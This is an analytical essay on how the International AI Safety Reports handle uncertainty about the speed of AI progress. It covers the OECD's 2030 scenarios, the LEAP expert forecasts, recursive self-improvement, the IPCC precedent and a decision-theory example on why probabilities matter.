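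A better test would be to assign AI systems at random to real, weeks-long projects and measure how much finished work clients accept per hour of human time, including time spent checking. If the amount of accepted work per hour rose along with benchmark scores, the scores would be a fair guide to progress. If the scores kept rising for several years and the amount of accepted work per hour didn't, the slow side would be right about the kind of progress most people care about.

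### Whether the inputs run short

This point is easier to check because people can count chips, power stations and money. In the 2025 Report, Bengio judged that scaling could continue at its existing pace until about 2030, but that this pace would more likely than not become infeasible after that. So even a reader who accepts the optimists' case for scaling has reason to expect it to weaken after a few years.

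Electric power and chip production look manageable until 2030. On current trends, the largest training runs that year would need between one and five gigawatts, and by 2024 a company had already bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply. One analysis found that chip production would allow training runs with 100,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's by 2030, ten times what the trend requires. Moving information between so many chips may be a harder limit. Estimates of the scale at which it would block a training run start at 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, about what the trend would reach in 2030.

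How much a shortage of data would slow AI progress depends on the field. Developers could run out of human-written text on the internet by 2030. They can reuse it, and training on the same text four times is roughly as useful as having four times as much text, but further repetition helps less. They can also train on material generated by models, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In medical research, checking an answer may take an experiment lasting months or years. A shortage of data might therefore leave AI improving quickly at mathematics and slowly at medicine, and a single word such as "rapid" would not describe both.

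Money could also slow progress. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If AI products don't earn enough, investors may stop funding these runs before the chips or electricity run out.

If computing power for the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate given in the 2026 Report, the largest run of early 2028 should use about 25 times as much as that of early 2026. A much smaller increase would show that scaling had slowed, but not necessarily that AI progress had slowed. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. An observer could conclude that shortages were holding AI back only if growth in capabilities fell along with growth in inputs.

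### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Developers already use AI to write code, select training data and help design chips. This could either give research a one-off boost or start a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next.

The early evidence on this loop is mixed. In a study that both full editions cite, AI agents did better than human experts at research engineering tasks when both had two hours, but worse when both had eight. Real research is harder than these tasks because its goals are often unclear and it can take a long time to learn whether a change has improved a model. Producing more code also doesn't help much when researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish.

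*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish a boost from a loop that sustains itself. Its models are built from elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% better models raise a laboratory's research output by 5%, and that each extra 1% of research output makes the next models 0.8% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. The original 10% gain leads to a further gain of 4%, then 1.6%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and total just under 17%, including the original 10%. If the product were 1.1 instead, the further gains would be 11%, then 12.1%, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

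Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for this, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI might become very good at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. The loop could then look strong on the laboratory's own measures but have little effect on the rest of the economy.

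Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of development. This fits the calculation, but a laboratory that had become 50% faster would also have found no doubling.

In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress becomes self-amplifying when the feedback from self-improvement is stronger than the rate at which further progress gets harder. A system can cross this threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, so the absence of a visible speed-up doesn't settle whether it has done so. Rapid progress doesn't settle it either, since a company with very productive researchers could advance rapidly without a self-amplifying loop. Looking at one company may also mislead, because improvements that companies share can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is.

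To settle the point, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each generation adds to research output, how much of that gain carries over into its successor, how long each cycle takes, and how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The fast side would be right about the feedback loop if the feedback kept outpacing the rising difficulty from one generation to the next, and if the gains appeared in a broad range of work as well as in AI research. If the feedback levelled off too low to keep up, perhaps because large experiments still took months, AI would speed up research without causing runaway acceleration.

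Whether AI systems can become good at searching for new methods also affects the dispute about scaling. Sceptics expect breakthroughs to be rare because they have been rare while people had to find them. Sceptics may be right that today's methods lack something essential, but AI systems that were good at this search could find it sooner than sceptics expect.

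## The 2030 scenarios and expert forecasts in the 2026 Report

Section 1.3 of the 2026 Report, "Capabilities by 2030", contains the OECD and Forecasting Research Institute work that Bengio's foreword introduces as "more specific scenarios and forecasts". The OECD contributed four descriptions of what AI might be like in 2030. The institute contributed a few numerical forecasts from its panel of experts, each about something narrow enough to check, such as a score on a mathematics test. The section gives no probability for any of the four scenarios.

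### The four scenarios

The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), a working paper that the OECD published on the same day as the 2026 Report. Section 1.3 of the Report contains a condensed version, and the working paper also gives the arguments for and against each scenario.

**Progress stalls.** The best AI systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, though easier to use and built into more products. They quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but they still make things up, and people have to write detailed prompts and check the results. They can't reliably learn new skills or complete long, complicated jobs. This could happen if bigger training runs stopped producing large improvements, if investors pulled out, or if nobody found another major new method. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose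 speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

There is some evidence for a stall. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model, but users in a public ranking did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, which was probably much smaller. However, Hobbs and colleagues think that researchers will probably find some useful innovations by 2030, and that scaling will probably bring at least small improvements even if it disappoints. Either would prevent a complete stall. They still class the scenario as plausible, but their own reasoning makes it look like the least plausible of the four.

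**Progress slows.** AI systems are useful assistants. They can do clearly defined computer work that takes a person hours or days, remember relevant facts and correct many of their own mistakes. They are still poor at picking up new skills, and robots work well mainly in controlled places such as factories and laboratories. The analogy is to antibiotic research, where scientists made rapid discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s and then ran out of easy ones.

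The case for a slowdown is partly about cost, since each main generation of GPT models has used roughly a hundred times the computing power of the one before. Another reason is that the gains from training models to reason in steps seem to carry over to other subjects less well than the gains from ordinary training. Developers had also been increasing the computing power for reasoning training about tenfold a year, and could probably keep that up only until some point in 2026, when it would use all the computing power they had for training. However, the five highest-spending US technology companies were on course to invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026, which suggests that they expected further scaling to be profitable.

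**Progress continues.** AI improves as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did in the previous five years. AI systems are like expert collaborators. People set the overall direction, and the systems carry out many digital tasks that might take a person a month. They learn on the job to some extent, and robots manage some tasks outside controlled settings. The comparison for this scenario is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades.

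Some of the evidence for this scenario comes from the same family of models as the pessimists' example. GPT-5 correctly answered 99.6% of the questions from a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, but users didn't prefer GPT-5 in the public ranking either. Some of the experts the OECD consulted explained this by saying that most people don't ask a chatbot for competition mathematics and so wouldn't notice the improvement. The main argument against the scenario is that weaknesses such as the inability to learn continually may persist even with new methods.

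**Progress accelerates.** In this scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work. They pursue broad goals, revise them when circumstances change and learn as they go, much like a capable remote colleague. Robots can do complex work in many industries but mostly still lag behind people. The 2026 Report compares this scenario to DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new techniques arrived.

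This scenario depends partly on AI speeding up its own development, and trials of AI coding assistants have found mixed effects on productivity. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with an assistant completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster.

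The four scenarios describe where AI stands in 2030 but don't specify how it gets there. For instance, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants, which Bengio and colleagues leave out. One is a "forgetful" AI that is creative and good at planning but has a weak memory. Another is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks, which some of the consulted experts thought plausible by 2030. Without this variant, the range in section 1.3 has a lower top end than the range in the working paper.

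### How the OECD built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research published up to October 2025, interviewed experts, and used standard foresight methods such as listing the drivers of a trend and asking how each might change. They then extended past trends to mid-2030 to make the scenarios more concrete. A separate OECD group of experts on the future of AI reviewed the drafts.

Hobbs and colleagues also scored each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, using an OECD scale on which 5 is roughly human level. AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Those scores stay the same if progress stalls. If progress accelerates, they rise to 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots. Hobbs and colleagues call the scores for 2030 hypothetical.

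They interviewed nine people:

- Yoshua Bengio, the Chair of the 2026 Report
- Stuart Russell, Nick Jennings, Gopal Ramchurn, Fredrik Heintz, Susan Leavy and Álvaro Soto, all senior advisers to it
- Jonas Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff help to run its secretariat
- Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University

So eight of the nine had a connection to the 2026 Report or to an organisation behind it, and Hobbs and colleagues also thank both of the Report's lead writers for their input. Bengio and colleagues say openly that they developed the scenarios in collaboration with the OECD. But a reader of section 1.3 could easily take the scenarios for an outside check on the writers' view that a wide range of outcomes is plausible, when they are closer to a longer statement of that view. The scenarios also don't carry the OECD's full authority, because the paper has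 the usual notice that it doesn't represent the official views of the organisation or its members.

Hobbs and colleagues assign the scenarios no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, but they do give something close to a ranking by reporting what the experts they asked expected. The experts expected performance in 2030 to be in line with the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. They all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, which for some included a stall or an acceleration, and they had little confidence in their own predictions.

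Section 1.3 doesn't mention that the interviewees' answers clustered around the middle two of the four scenarios. A policymaker would probably like to know this, but the omission is minor because the interviews were too few, and the interviewees too closely connected, to show what the wider field expects.

### One task in four scenarios

The length of software task that an AI system can complete is the best way to compare the scenarios, because Hobbs and colleagues apply a simple rule to it in each. They start from METR's measurements. In 2025, the best system could complete tasks that take a person 137 minutes, succeeding half the time, and this length had been doubling about every seven months. (Elsewhere in the paper they give GPT-5's figure as 217 minutes, which looks like a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.)

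They did the same for six other kinds of task, two of which are in the table: using a computer to reach a specific goal and driving without human help. The lengths are for mid-2030, at a 50% success rate.

| Scenario | Rule | Software | Computer use | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | task length doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours | 10 hours |
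| Continues | doubling time stays the same | 24 days | over 1 month | 1 day |
| Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | over 1 month | over 1 month | 1 day |

The 24-day figure for software comes from eight doublings in 56 months, which turn 137 minutes into about 35,000. The figure counts 24-hour days, so in working time it is about 585 hours, or nearly 15 forty-hour weeks. The written description of the same scenario is much more modest than that, with AI doing tasks that might take a person a month.

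The success rate also makes a large difference. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 could manage tasks of only 26 minutes. Eight doublings take that to about 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. This explains an apparent contradiction in section 1.3, where Bengio and colleagues project that at the current rate AI will complete software tasks lasting "several days" by 2030, and a few pages later describe continued progress as AI doing a month's work. The "several days" projection uses the stricter 80% standard. The month's-work scenario has no stated success rate, but the trend lines behind it in the OECD's boxes use 50%.

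If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, only four or five fit into the same period, and the resulting task length is 2 days instead of 24. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. The formula then gives an infinite task length some time in 2031, which is not credible. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at a task length of one month, where they think the measure breaks down, and describe the 10% as relatively arbitrary.

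They also show how much the timing depends on acceleration. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, AI would reach the capabilities in the accelerated scenario in 2027. At 3%, it would reach them in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037. On this measure, AI would reach the same capabilities about seven years later if progress "continues" than if it "accelerates".

The columns for computer use and driving show that the same scenario label can cover very different outcomes. Driving was doubling only every 20 months, so it reaches about a day whether progress continues or accelerates. Computer use started at under two minutes but was doubling every four months, so it overtakes software if progress continues. The other trends rest on less data than the software trend.

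The stalled scenario's four-hour level already looks too low for software. METR has difficulty measuring tasks above 16 hours, which would be unlikely if the best systems had stopped at four. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level.

### How the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel

The institute's numbers come instead from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. The institute plans to run the panel for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute surveys 339 experts every month. It looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists from non-governmental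 organisations.

Each survey has a theme. The first three covered general AI progress, science and medicine, and the effects on society. The fourth covered AI's role in AI research, as the institute explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on a survey in the first three rounds. They also write down their reasons, which can help explain why two of them give very different numbers.

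For most numerical questions, each expert gives three answers. If an expert answers 4%, 7% and 11% when asked what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the true figure will be below 4%, a 50% chance that it will be below 7%, and a 75% chance that it will be below 11%. The institute publishes the median of the experts' middle answers, so when it reports 7%, about half the panel expects a higher figure.

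The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and that the public expected less on most questions. The median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public said 50%.

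The institute picked its experts for their prominence, so the results may not represent everyone who works on AI. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered the second survey were 97 research staff from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Roughly three-quarters of them were not AI researchers. This mix may not distort the results much, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups.

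The money came partly from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supported the panel as part of its work on the potential risks of advanced AI. Its grant was $1,071,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Most of the panel expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, which is not the result the funder would have wanted if it preferred alarming forecasts. One of the paper's co-authors is Arvind Narayanan, the senior adviser to the 2026 Report who compares AI to electricity.

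### The forecasts in section 1.3

Bengio and colleagues use the institute's study for three statements about the future.

The first forecast is about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The 2026 Report says that experts see a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best 2025 score it cites is about 25%, for GPT-5. The Report calls the problems "undergraduate-level", which understates their difficulty. Later in the section, it says that about a quarter are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the hardest quarter are research questions that can take a top mathematician days.

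They also report a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues round this to 7% and give a starting point of about 1%. The third statement, which gives no figure, is that driverless vehicles will still be in limited use in 2030. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips, which may or may not count as limited use.

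The main omission is the spread of the forecasts, which is odd for a report whose central message about pace is that experts disagree. On FrontierMath, 23% of the experts had a median forecast that AI would score 90% or more by 2030. Section 1.3 doesn't include the question of whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, on which a quarter of the panel put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. A median alone doesn't show the disagreement between experts, which accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, or each expert's own uncertainty, which accounted for the other half.

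A fourth set of forecasts, from a separate pilot study, addresses acceleration more directly. Forecasters estimated how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% when they imagined that AI was already better than human researchers at month-long research projects. Bengio and colleagues seem to mean the superforecasters here, but the wording isn't clear. If so, imagining such capable AI roughly doubled the superforecasters' estimate, but they still thought acceleration was unlikely.

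LEAP also included a question that comes much closer to estimating the probabilities of the OECD's scenarios, but section 1.3 doesn't use it. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI stays close to its current level, much as in the OECD's stall scenario. The rapid one is closest to what some company leaders predict. The average probabilities were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

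These percentages answer a question about what the average panelist would say in 2030, which isn't quite the same as what will happen. An expert who is sure that opinion will still be divided then, with 23% of the panel calling the progress rapid, might write 23% without meaning that rapid progress has about one chance in four. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post thanks the institute for revising the post and the paper after an error of this kind. The comment doesn't name the question, but the description fits this one. Bengio and colleagues may have left the figures out for that reason, or because the institute's three scenarios don't correspond exactly to the OECD's four. Even read loosely, the answers suggest that the panel thought an outcome between the extremes was more likely than either extreme. The OECD's interviewees leaned the same way.

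### How far Bengio and colleagues go

Bengio and colleagues are mostly careful to distinguish quoting a forecast from endorsing it. They attribute the FrontierMath and electricity figures to the institute's experts and never say that they expect the same, so it would be wrong to write that the International AI Safety Report predicts 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. They are less careful in one heading, which says that "experts expect progress in problem-solving to continue". The only survey evidence beneath it is this one panel's forecast for one mathematics test.

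After setting out the OECD's four scenarios, the 2026 Report states as its own conclusion that progress by 2030 could plausibly range from stagnation to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance. This endorses only the claim that none of the four scenarios can be ruled out.

The executive summary also says that current trends are "consistent with continued improvement". Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because five years of steady gains are consistent with both a sixth year of gains and a plateau that begins next month. It also doesn't favour fast progress over slow, since AI continues to improve in three of the four scenarios, including the one where progress slows.

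The opening summary of section 1.3 makes a stronger claim. Bengio and colleagues write that key trends since January 2025 "suggest that capabilities will continue improving". They point to companies' investment in data centres, though Hobbs and colleagues note that some of this spending may pay for running existing models for more customers. The wording treats continued improvement as more likely than a stall. Bengio and colleagues still list a plateau among the plausible outcomes, which is consistent as long as plausible doesn't mean equally likely.

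## Why the reports gave a range and no forecast of their own

None of the three editions assigns probabilities to the speeds or scenarios it lists, though the 2026 Report quotes a few outside forecasts. The writers give their reasons in scattered remarks near the range statements, and most of these remarks describe the state of the field. Other explanations, such as the need to keep the support of nominees from some 30 governments, are inferences from how the series works.

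### The reasons the writers give

The Interim Report gives the most direct reason in a heading of its executive summary, which says that experts have "no consensus on how to predict future progress" and that this makes a wide range of scenarios appear possible. So the range follows from the lack of an agreed method, which section 2.4 mentions again.

The Interim Report also describes research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". It says it often doesn't "put forward confident views" because consensus on the risks is still forming, and that it instead offers a snapshot of current understanding. This reason applies to the whole report and concerns risks more than speed, so it explains the missing forecast only indirectly.

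Another reason is that faster progress may depend on breakthroughs, whose timing is hard to predict. Bengio writes in the 2025 Report that such events are rare, so there is little data on them, and that they "cannot be easily forecasted by extrapolating past trends".

By 2026 the list of obstacles to forecasting had grown. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain a given ability, or when extra computing power and data will stop improving AI systems. Researchers also have very little evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. Even a perfect forecast of test scores would leave real-world effects highly uncertain.

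Their figures for algorithmic efficiency show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Studies suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, but can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. After four years, a twofold yearly gain adds up to a factor of 16 and a sixfold gain to a factor of about 1,300. (The 2026 Report says that progress at the upper end would mean 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. That is closer to what a twofold or threefold gain would produce.)

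The remaining reason, besides the difficulty of making a forecast, is that policymakers may be able to manage without one. The 2025 Report told them to account for all three speeds. A year later, Bengio and colleagues warned them against both underestimating capabilities that emerge rapidly and overreacting to technical advances that may have no practical use. They concluded that the risk of either mistake makes "contingency planning across multiple scenarios essential".

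### How well those reasons hold up

The International AI Safety Report could still have listed several estimates and explained how each forecaster arrived at theirs, even though the lack of an agreed method rules out a consensus date. Those estimates would have been more useful to readers than a statement that forecasts vary.

Estimates were also available when the Interim Report came out. Four months earlier, in January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues had published a survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines might outperform people at every task. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were quoting forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, so they seem to have decided that they could report numbers even though the field still had no agreed method.

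A better argument against relying on expert estimates is that a spread of opinions isn't a measurement, and experts can share a blind spot. Bengio notes in the 2025 Report that progress on widely used tests had often surpassed experts' expectations, and he had misjudged one of those tests himself. People also tend to drop caveats when they repeat numbers, so an official might copy "20%" into a briefing without saying what it refers to. But writers can deal with both problems by printing each estimate with its definition and the forecasters' past accuracy.

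The argument about breakthroughs is only partly right. Suppose, as an invented example, that major breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every ten years. The chance of at least one in the next five years is then 39%. With so few past cases, the true average could as easily be one every five years, which gives 63%, or one every twenty, which gives 22%. People would also argue about what counts as a breakthrough, and AI systems that were good at research could raise the rate. The forecast is therefore very uncertain, but a planner can still learn from it that the chance of a breakthrough is neither negligible nor close to 100%.

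Unsettled science is also a reason to give wide probability ranges. It is a stronger reason to give no probabilities if the writers' job is to summarise published work and nobody has published a credible estimate. This justification was stronger in 2024 than in 2026.

### What the role of governments might explain

One could argue that the governments' nominees are the reason the reports gave no forecast. A government that is subsidising data centres might not welcome a high probability of a plateau, and one that has promised light regulation might not welcome a high probability of acceleration. Almost anyone can accept the range "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". Under the procedures, the Chair also seeks consensus when panel members disagree.

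This inference rests on weak evidence. The nominees comment on drafts but have no vote. The 2026 Report also includes forecasters' probabilities, although its panel was about as large as the earlier ones, so the nominees' presence was evidently not enough to keep numbers out.

Disagreement among the contributors is a simpler explanation. The senior advisers to both full editions include Hinton, who takes the possibility of very capable AI seriously; Narayanan, who expects its effects to take decades; and Daron Acemoglu, an economist whose published estimates of AI's effect on productivity are modest. No single number would have represented all three. Bengio had the authority to choose one anyway, but the report would then have contained his personal forecast despite its disclaimer that it should not be taken as his view.

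The International AI Safety Report treats other disputes in much the same way. The 2025 report says some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be so great. It doesn't say how many experts are in each group. If the report generally handles disagreement this way, we don't need to invoke governments to explain why it gave a range of speeds for AI progress.

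The reports may also lack a forecast of their own because any forecast has to assume something about what governments will do, and the first two editions left regulation out. In 2025 Bengio also worried that uncertainty about AI's future can make people fatalistic, and stressed that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path they take. A single forecast might have encouraged that fatalism.

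### The climate panel's argument over probabilities

Climate scientists had already argued about whether to attach probabilities to futures that depend on human choices. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website about the Interim Report, Bengio wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was an inspiration for the AI reports.

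In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It based them on four storylines about population, economic growth and technology, and gave none of the scenarios a probability. The following year, it used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

In a 2001 *Nature* article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that if the experts who built the scenarios wouldn't estimate how likely 5.8°C of warming was, people who knew less would make their own guesses. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know whether that much warming is a remote possibility or a serious one.

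They could easily guess wrong, for instance by treating every temperature in the range as equally likely. Warming depends on both emissions and the climate's sensitivity to them. An extreme temperature requires both to be extreme, so it is less likely than one in the middle of the range. Similarly, with two dice, a total of seven is six times as likely as a total of twelve, even though each number on a die is equally likely.

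Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that summer. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can base probabilities on repeated observations, but countries' energy choices over the twenty-first century can be observed only once. A probability for an emissions scenario would therefore be an opinion that looked like a scientific finding, and it might lead people to ignore futures that the experts had wrongly thought unlikely.

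The IPCC has mostly avoided assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios, though its 2021 assessment noted that the highest-emission scenarios were now considered unlikely because of changes in the energy sector. It freely gives probabilities for physical outcomes, such as how much warming would follow from a given emissions path, and uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66%.

The IPCC is also a test of the inference about governments. Its summaries for policymakers contain probabilities, even though member governments approve each summary line by line and so have far more power over it than the nominees have over the AI reports.

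The International AI Safety Report could try a similar division, treating investment and regulation as scenarios and estimating how capabilities would respond in each. A statement might then read: "If training computation grows fivefold a year, there is a 60% chance that AI can do month-long software projects by 2030." (The 60% is invented.) The 2026 Report includes conditional projections, such as what AI will be able to do if current rates continue, but it doesn't give their probabilities.

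This would be harder for AI than for the climate. Physics constrains how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide, and scientists can check their models against a long record. Scaling laws are a weaker guide, since they don't predict how useful a system will be. If AI starts to do AI research, better systems would also change how fast the inputs grow, so the two halves of the problem would overlap.

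In one respect, though, AI forecasters have an easier task than climate forecasters. Nobody working in 2001 could expect to see what emissions would be in 2100, but people can check a forecast about AI in 2027 within a year or two. After enough such forecasts, they can see whose probabilities deserve trust. This weakens the objection that such probabilities are only opinions, although nobody can use a forecaster's track record to tell whether a government will suddenly restrict AI development.

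### What a missing probability does to a decision

An invented example shows when a policymaker needs the probability. Suppose a government can prepare for a rapid acceleration in AI progress at a cost of 10. If the acceleration comes, it causes losses of 100 if the government hasn't prepared and 40 if it has. If it doesn't come, there are no losses. The total costs are then:

| | Progress accelerates | Progress doesn't accelerate |
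|---|---|---|
| The government prepares | 50 | 10 |
| The government doesn't prepare | 100 | 0 |

If the probability of acceleration is *p*, the expected cost is 10 + 40*p* with preparation and 100*p* without it. The two are equal when *p* is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Preparing is cheaper for the government on average only when *p* is higher than that.

The two medians from the pilot study in the 2026 Report, 20% from AI specialists and 8% from superforecasters, fall on either side of this threshold. At 20%, the expected cost is 18 if the government prepares and 20 if it doesn't, so it should prepare. At 8%, the expected cost is 13.2 if it prepares and 8 if it doesn't, so it should not. With these costs, a policymaker who reads only that acceleration is "plausible" can't tell whether to prepare.

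A government without a probability could instead choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means how much more the government pays than if it had known what was coming. If it prepares and progress doesn't accelerate, its regret is 10. If it doesn't prepare and progress accelerates, it pays 100 when it could have paid 50, so its regret is 50. By this rule, it should prepare.

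A reader who follows this rule ignores probability, so they would prepare even if acceleration had a 1-in-1,000 chance, when the expected loss would be about 10 from preparing and 0.1 from doing nothing. But they would not prepare if the writers had left acceleration off the list. The writers' choice of scenarios therefore determines whether this reader prepares, even though the writers recommend nothing and give no odds.

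The rule also makes the government act as if it had a probability in mind. When there are two options and two outcomes, and neither option is better in both, minimising the largest regret always leads to the same choice as assuming each outcome has a 50% chance. This supports Schneider's point, since a reader given no probabilities may use poor ones without realising it.

However, the example leaves out a point in the writers' favour, which is that governments can often take a cheap first step and wait for more evidence. Suppose that monitoring AI companies costs 2 and gives enough warning to reduce the losses from acceleration to 60. Monitoring then has the lowest expected cost of the three options whenever the chance of acceleration is between 5% and 40%. The government should therefore monitor the companies whether it accepts the AI specialists' forecast or the superforecasters'.

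Bengio and colleagues similarly say that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can adapt to changes in the pace of AI. With such options, a government doesn't need a precise forecast, but it still needs to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 20%, and the word "plausible" could describe either.

### What the contributors say in their own names

In 2024, Bengio himself left the pace of AI progress as open as the Interim Report did. In his website post, he wrote that the trends behind AI progress "could plateau at any moment", or could accelerate if AI became a tool for AI research. He also wanted societies to act as soon as possible, partly because the date of human-level AI was so uncertain.

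In an October 2025 article for Transformer, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that recent evidence suggested AI capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". The first Key Update, published the same day, does not rank the likelihood of these outcomes in its opening pages.

They based this on the gains of 2025, which they took as a sign that developers still had clever techniques to discover. Models had improved considerably at mathematics and science, largely without bigger training runs. The best score on GPQA Diamond, for example, rose from about 75% to 85% in less than a year. The inference is reasonable, but one productive technique doesn't guarantee another, and developers may use up the easy gains from the one they have.

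Their claim is also weaker than it may sound. Someone who gave continued improvement a 55% chance and a plateau 45% could agree with it, and so could someone who expected slow improvement. They go a little further at the end of the article, saying that AI continues to advance rapidly in "many" of the possible futures, but they don't say how probable those futures are.

In the 2026 Report, the same three people again listed a plateau as a plausible outcome and said that experts had little consensus on which outcome was most likely. They can think a plateau unlikely and still report accurately that other experts disagree. But a policymaker who read only the Report's statement of the range would not know that its Chair and both lead writers had publicly called a plateau the less likely outcome four months earlier.

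In September 2026, Bengio co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what might happen if AI took over AI research. Its 22 authors also include Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Those from AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

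An intelligence explosion here means that AI makes years of progress in months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, estimates that only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because companies can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. As evidence that automation has begun, the summary cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

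*AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese article by 董, gives the main calculation from the paper it covers. The calculation depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, progress keeps speeding up when *r* is above 1. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. If research were fully automated and *r* stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

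The estimates of *r* come from a period when people did most of the research, and the returns could fall once AI systems have made the easier discoveries. InfoCom reports that the authors treat the explosion as uncertain, and that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. According to GovAI's summary, preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome these obstacles. The two accounts are compatible because both describe what could happen.

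The tone is nevertheless much more urgent than in the 2026 Report, where Bengio and colleagues said that researchers had minimal empirical understanding of this feedback loop. Newer evidence probably explains a good part of the difference, since the 2026 Report drew on work published before December 2025 and Anthropic's 26% came months later. Bengio may well also have been freer to speak outside the official series.

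Even in this paper, which had no government nominees, the main claim is that an explosion "could" happen, and GovAI's opening summary gives no probability for it. The paper does make the kind of policy proposals that the official reports rule out. It proposes placing auditors inside the leading AI companies and requiring those companies to report how fast AI is progressing and how much of their research is automated. InfoCom also lists proposed limits on how quickly capabilities may grow.

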